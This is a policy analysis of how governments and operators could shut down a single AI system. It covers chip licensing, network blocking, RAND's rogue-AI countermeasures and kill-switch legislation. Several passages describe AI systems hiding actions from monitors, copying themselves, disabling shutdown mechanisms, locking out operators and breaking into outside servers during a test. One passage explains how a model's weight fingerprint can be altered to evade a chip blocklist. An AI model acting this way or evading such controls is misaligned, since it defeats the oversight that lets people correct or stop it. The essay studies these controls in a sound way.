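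Whether the second block was also more precise depends on the government's target. If that was Telegram itself, every lost user was intended, but if it was independent news, the block affected the wrong channels more. OSW reports that pro-government channels lost about 40 percent of their views in the second half of March, while opposition channels lost only 17 percent because their readers were more likely to use VPNs. Russian troops at the front also lost a useful means of communication.

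Filtering of this kind could cut a country off from an AI company, but it would have trouble blocking only one of the company's models. Requests for different models often go to the same address, and the model's name is inside the encrypted request, where a filter cannot read it. The model would also keep running for everyone abroad, so the block would not stop an AI system from attacking targets in other countries unless those countries blocked it too.

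### Why some addresses are worse to block than others

The damage from Spain's football blocks varied widely from one address to another. Over its full study period, OONI found 7,441 blocked addresses and 554,507 affected domain names, about 6 percent of the 9.2 million names it tested. Some of those names also had addresses that were not blocked.

| Network | Blocked addresses | Affected names | Names per address |
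|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 3 |
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |

Amazon had more than half of the blocked addresses but only 2 percent of the affected names. Leaving Cloudflare's main network unblocked would have avoided about 90 percent of the collateral damage. OONI cites a 2023 paper from the European Union's intellectual property office that recommends exempting addresses known to host many sites. The paper also acknowledges that blocking addresses may be the only practical option when a host will not cooperate.

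However, if the authorities published an exemption for shared addresses, a pirate service would only have to rent space behind one to avoid being blocked. To remove it, the authorities would need help from the company that runs the shared machines, which can tell its customers apart. In December 2024 a court in Barcelona ordered internet providers to block addresses, and in February 2026 LALIGA reportedly obtained orders requiring two VPN companies to block 16 named websites.

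### Licensing the chip

A government that controls neither the host nor the network might still have influence over the chips, because only a few companies design and make the most advanced ones. Some researchers propose chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews these designs and other ways of controlling AI hardware.

In one design, the chip contains a counter that falls as the chip computes. Before the counter reaches zero, the owner has to obtain a new licence carrying the authority's digital signature. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and, if the signature is valid, refills the counter. If the authority refuses to issue a licence, the counter reaches zero and the chip stops. In another version, the chip slows to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping.

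The owner has physical access to the chip and might try to remove the part that checks licences. James Petrie, who proposed the counter design, therefore suggests spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100.

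Ansari says such off-switches need further research. One estimate in the review is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. Until then, a target AI system could run on older chips without the switch.

The licence also permits a whole chip to calculate, and one chip can run many models. Alibaba's Aegaeon system switches a chip between models in under a second, so withholding one licence could interrupt several models. The target's operator could also load the weights onto another chip that still had a licence. To stop one model, an authority would need an up-to-date list of the chips running it, and only the operator or host is likely to have that list.

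To stop a model directly, the chip would have to recognise it. Under a proposal called FlexHEG, a second processor in a sealed enclosure would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This processor could, in principle, calculate a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights as they load and reject the model if its fingerprint was on a banned list. But changing one weight among 13 billion produces a different fingerprint, so the operator could evade the list almost at once. A list of permitted fingerprints would be harder to evade, but it would also stop every unregistered model, including a customer's latest fine-tuned version.

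A chip's location is easier to verify than the work it is doing. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. An authority could then refuse licences to chips outside an approved region. This comes closer to jamming because it restricts use by location, but it also stops every model running on chips outside that region.

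### Power cuts, pulses and shutting down the internet

A power cut affects every model running on the machines that lose power, and it may also affect homes and hospitals on the same supply. It can stop a machine whose software no longer responds to commands, provided the backup generators stop too. It is still narrow compared with some measures researchers have considered for the worst emergencies.

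In the RAND Corporation study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) imagines an AI that has escaped human control, may have copied itself around the world and threatens human life on a vast scale. The study considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect.

The most destructive option is a series of nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the pulse's strength tenfold, and large computing centres may be better shielded than most buildings. The pulses might therefore spare the AI's chips while wrecking the power grid, which everybody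 else needs and the AI might need too. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

The purpose of a worldwide internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. It would also disrupt banking, public safety, industrial controls and the people trying to organise a response. Vermeer doubts that one government could do it. The internet has many alternative routes, most of them outside American control, and a capable AI might find ways around the damage. Even a successful shutdown would leave existing copies running.

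The third option is to release other software against the AI. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and another would find and delete the AI's copies. Only this option targets the AI itself, so it could do the least damage to everything else. But nobody has shown that it would work, and the software that deletes copies might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too.

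Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and recommends prevention and planning with other countries. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because they are hard to extend worldwide. But where officials know which machines to stop, Vermeer suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a pulse.

To disable one AI system without its operator's help, an outsider has to know which machines to stop. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was to establish who or what was responsible. An outsider who cannot identify the target must either wait or attack everything that might be it.

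### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some strategists want states to be able to stop a rival's AI project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage is supposed to discourage such bids.

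A state's threat to disable a rival's AI project is more believable if it can do so without crippling the rival's hospitals and banks, since an attack on those could start a war. A large training run is a better target in this respect than a commercial AI service because it usually has a large block of chips to itself, so interrupting it affects few bystanders. A cyberattack that reached only the training software might affect no bystanders at all. A strike on the building would stop everything else inside, and a power failure might spread beyond the building.

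An attack that hits only the project may not stop it, because developers save copies of a model as it trains. If one copy is in another building, the project can restart from that copy once it has chips. The rival could also divide the work among several sites or hide it in a data centre that serves ordinary customers. The attacker would then have to choose, as in Spain, between sparing a shared facility and accepting the damage to its other users.

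A supporter of the strategy could reply that deterrence doesn't require permanent destruction. If a state loses months of time and billions of dollars' worth of chips on each attempt, it may decide not to try. States could also agree to build their most advanced AI data centres away from cities and ordinary cloud services, which would reduce the harm to bystanders. But the operator would have to choose this separation before any attack, much as Europe chose to move its signals away from the M-code. A government that expected sabotage might prefer to keep its project among civilian services, where an attack would be harder to justify.

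### When anyone can download the weights

All these measures depend on the target running in a limited number of places, and publishing a model's weights removes that limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI models while they are in use and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But the ratings are for models run by a commercial provider. They apply much less when people run an open model on their own machines, because there is no provider to check the user or refuse the request.

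Stopping one host has little effect if others have the same file. Suppose 200 people hold copies, and the authorities have an independent 99 percent chance of finding and deleting each one. The chance that they delete all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Otherwise, at least one copy survives, and its owner can share it again. Downloading a 26-gigabyte model takes about 35 minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

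A jammer can disable every satellite receiver in an area without finding any of them, because the receivers need a continuous signal from outside. A model on a laptop needs no signal once it has been downloaded, so it can't be disabled this way. Cutting off the internet would stop it from reaching other computers, but the owner could still ask it questions and use the answers.

Removing the file from major download sites may still reduce use, since many people won't look further. Larger models need expensive chips, so fewer people can run them at home. Cloud companies could also refuse to host a listed model for customers whose software they can inspect. These obstacles reduce the residual share but don't eliminate it, and they are least effective against determined users, who may be the reason for the order. Ansari finds none of the 20 controls adequate against a highly capable state that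 runs the model itself.

### Who else could use the switch?

A switch that works without the operator's consent also works for anyone who takes control of it. If thieves stole the key that signs chip licences, they could keep a banned system running by issuing licences to its chips. If attackers blocked the authority's servers for long enough, every chip that depended on those servers would stop when its licence expired. A precise switch also makes smaller attacks possible. An intruder could disable one hospital's AI system or one company's chips, and the owner might at first mistake the attack for a fault.

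Governments could share control so that no single one can misuse it, but this depends on how many signatures a licence renewal needs. Suppose five governments each hold a signing key. If renewal needs all five signatures, any one government can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs three, the chips stop only if at least three governments refuse, and a thief has to steal three keys to forge a licence. Ansari considers the political objection to remote disabling more serious than the technical one, because many states would not accept chips that a foreign power could switch off. Europe had a similar worry about depending on GPS.

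A government can also use selective blocking to pressure its own citizens and companies. A total internet shutdown hurts the officials who order it, but exceptions let them keep the services they need. During Russia's mobile internet shutdowns, which cut off central Moscow for nearly three weeks in March 2026, only services on an approved list are meant to work. According to Mediazona, the FSB told several major banks to install equipment that would give it access to customers' communications, and those that didn't comply lost their place on the list.

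## How narrow do shutdown laws and bills require an order to be?

An outsider usually needs the operator's help to stop one AI system without disrupting the others. A law can compel that help and limit how much else an order may stop.

The most detailed American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse.

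The bill's prospects look poor. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. Senator Kennedy was then preparing a separate bill on shutdown mechanisms.

### Required abilities and optional ones

Lieu's office published the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in a copy dated ten days before the bill's introduction. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to:

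- stop inference, so that the AI produces no more output
- end users' access
- suspend access for an account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the technology down.

The third ability is the narrowest. Microsoft did something similar when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, and the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks a use pattern. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth ability adds to the first two. Shutting down might include halting training, or ending programs that an agent has already started elsewhere.

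The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow a model's output, give it fewer chips, disable one of its capabilities or suspend it. It might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

Because the Secretary only has to consider these measures, the final rules could omit them. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but the bill lists it as optional. An emergency order could still call for throttling, but the company might not have built the controls to do it.

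Moving dependent operations to an earlier version would reduce collateral disruption the most, because it gives customers a fallback. This works only if there are enough chips to serve them on the earlier version and it does not share the fault that led to the order. For example, a company that withdrew a model for deceiving its monitors would want to check whether the earlier version also deceives them before moving customers to it.

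### Where "deployment corrections" comes from

The bill calls the graduated measures a "deployment-corrections framework". The phrase goes back to *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 report by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued that some catastrophic risks may appear only after a model's release, so developers need responses between doing nothing and withdrawing the model.

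*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises developers' options as restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features or uses, and shutting it down fully. Developers can combine these options, and need logging, monitoring and preset thresholds to know when to apply them.

O'Brien and colleagues designed the framework for developers that control access to their models through an interface. It doesn't work for weights that anyone can download. They divided the process into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and advised developers to agree with business customers in advance that such corrections might happen. The bill adopts the range of measures and gives a government department the power to order some of them. It contains much less on preparation and recovery, the two stages that matter most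 to services that depend on a model.

### What an emergency order could stop

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the technology of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
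- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second definition requires a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that hid a failed test from a monitoring program might meet the third. Because the triggers are this broad, the bill's limits on the order itself matter a great deal.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The clause does not mention bystanders. Suppose two models hide the same kind of action from their monitors. Hobbyists use one, and hospitals use the other to sort emergency patients. Because the incidents are identical, the clause would seem to allow the same order for both, although shutting down the hospitals' model could do far more harm.

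The bill mentions disruption to critical infrastructure only as something the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. Good rules could help protect that infrastructure in an emergency, for example by requiring AI companies to keep a list of the hospitals and power companies that depend on each model. Most customers would still have no protection, because American law defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would severely damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the loss of Fable 5, would be very unlikely to qualify.

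Courts might partly fill this gap. American judges can overturn an agency's decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, and a company could argue that harm to its other customers was one. But the shutdown would normally happen before a court ruled. The company would have 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, which could suspend it under the court's ordinary rules.

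The bill does not let customers appeal an order themselves. It also sets no expiry date for orders and no test for lifting them.

After receiving an order, the company would have to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable" and explain how the order might affect them. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so customers might learn of the shutdown only when their software stopped working. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its activity), which keeps evidence and makes it possible to restore the model. It could copy both to ordinary storage, freeing the chips to run the models that take over.

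The Secretary would then verify that the company had carried out the order and report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered. Neither duty expressly includes counting the people who lost service unnecessarily.

The penalties also favour broad shutdowns. A company that violated the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day, but the bill has no penalty for shutting down too much. A technology that just met the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would earn about $1.4 million a day, so a day of violation could cost about 15 times as much as a day of lost sales. Anthropic faced a similar imbalance in June 2026.

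### One model or everything built on it?

The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Its definition of an AI system includes artificial intelligence and any software or tool that "operates autonomously" by using it. A large model clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a travel agency's booking agent does, because the agency spent almost nothing on computing but built the agent on a model that exceeds the threshold.

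The rest of the bill suggests that "technology" usually means the model, because the bill refers separately to companies that operate "a system that incorporates such technology" and to operations that depend on the technology. On that reading, an order to shut down the technology would stop every product built on the model, so an order against the model beneath Fable 5 would also stop Mythos 5. If each product counted as its own technology, the Secretary could shut down one and leave the other running, but the model could still cause the same trouble in other products.

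The law covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, a new model could fall outside the law for months. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025 and the law would not have covered Anthropic for that model in 2026. If "technology" means the whole Claude family, the law probably would have covered Anthropic, but then an order to shut down the "technology" might include all the older models.

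The Secretary could settle this, because the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would make those updates, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A rule could, for instance, require every order to name the model, product or account it is meant to stop.

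### Incidents that begin in a test

Lieu's office cites the June restrictions on Anthropic's models and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reasons for the bill. The emergency power might not have applied to either.

In June, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the government did not publicly connect the bypass to any deaths or large losses. The model did what the researchers asked, so it is hard to call this a loss of control. Their work may also have counted as testing, which the bill excludes.

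The exclusion matters even more for the July attack, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

On the first point, the government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment", and that a test is no longer in one once the agents are running code on another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could argue that the test had not ended because the agents were still working on their assigned task.

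Some exclusion for testing is necessary because researchers deliberately try to make models hide their abilities or resist shutdown. Without one, companies might have to report each success as an incident within 15 days, and they might then test less. Congress could narrow the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment, so that the law would apply as soon as an agent reached an outside system. The law would also have to cover unreleased models to reach the main model in the July attack.

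### Europe, California and the United Kingdom

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

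Article 93 does not mention the model's other customers. But EU bodies must generally choose the least burdensome measure that will achieve their aim, so a provider could object to a full recall if a narrower restriction would work.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 calls for a design that lets the person overseeing the system halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Stopping one system this way may leave the underlying model and its other users unaffected. The safe state protects people who depend on that system or are near it, but it doesn't guarantee anything for other systems on the same chips.

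California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a much broader switch. Developers of the largest models would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, many fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software. Legal scholars debated the bill in Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024).

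That definition covers fine-tuned descendants that an operator might otherwise miss, so it reduces the residual share. It also makes a shutdown as broad as possible for customers who use those versions. But SB 1047 required developers to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that shutting down a model or particular derivatives would disrupt critical infrastructure. That duty fell on the company that would carry out the shutdown, while the AI Kill Switch Act gives a similar duty to the officials writing the rules. SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using for AI models. California's later AI safety law, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

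In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations that let a minister shut down AI systems or entire data centres. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

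The amendment does not require the minister to try stopping the AI system before closing the data centre. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption to essential services, which closing a large data centre might cause. The amendment applies only to AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK, so a shutdown would nearly always affect many users.

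The British government opposes such powers and in September rejected proposals from MPs and members of the House of Lords, including one by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, who called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which aims to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November.

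| Law or proposal | Target | Trigger | Who decides | Duty to limit collateral disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | A costly AI system, or one account, user or use pattern | A covered incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order must be proportionate to the incident; rules must take account of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model | Commission finds action necessary and appropriate | European Commission | General EU principle of proportionality |
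| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One high-risk system | Overseer sees a need to stop it | Person overseeing the system | System must halt in a safe state |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | A model, its training and its derivatives | Conditions in the developer's safety plan | Developer | Developer must consider critical infrastructure, as appropriate |
| Sobel's amendment (UK proposal) | AI systems or whole data centres | AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Government minister | None stated |

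### Does anyone have to test the switch?

None of these laws and bills expressly requires an operator to show that it can stop one system while the others keep running. Some come closer than others to requiring a test of the shutdown itself.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against its design requirements, which include a stop control. A provider could pass by showing that its own system halts safely. Sobel's amendment calls for "regular emergency exercises" to check that a data centre can receive and carry out a shutdown order, but switching off the whole building would satisfy that wording. SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit of developers' compliance from 2026, but it asked for the ability to carry out a full shutdown.

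The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" but does not require them to test it. The Secretary could require tests by rule. Otherwise, the first full test might come during an emergency, since the bill's audits take place after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might avoid a penalty by repairing it within that time, even if the failure had let the targeted system keep running.

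### The case for a shutdown law and the case against

The American government has already shown that it can force a model offline. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would name a decision-maker, list the triggers, provide for appeals and let officials choose a more suitable target. Operators can already act on the accounts and use patterns the bill mentions, but not on nationality.

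Supporters also want companies to build the controls before they need them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the controls to a car's brakes and expects developers that have them to win more business. That may be true of a switch that can stop one faulty agent, but a hospital might be more reluctant to rely on a model that an official could withdraw without notice.

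Some critics doubt that a switch would work when most needed. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the idea as science fiction and describes a scenario in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out its operators. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that capable models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. These are good reasons to put the switch on machines the AI cannot reach, though the bill doesn't require that. They are weaker as an argument against having any switch, because many orders would concern a model that was not resisting.

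The British government objects that a block in Britain would not stop people in other countries from developing or misusing a dangerous model, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The objection is right about a model hosted abroad, but it is less persuasive about an AI system running in a British data centre, which a British order could stop.

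Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would use the switch but leaves much of what it would shut off to the department's rules. Those rules are due within 90 days of enactment, but the department has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to build the switch three months before they receive that guidance.
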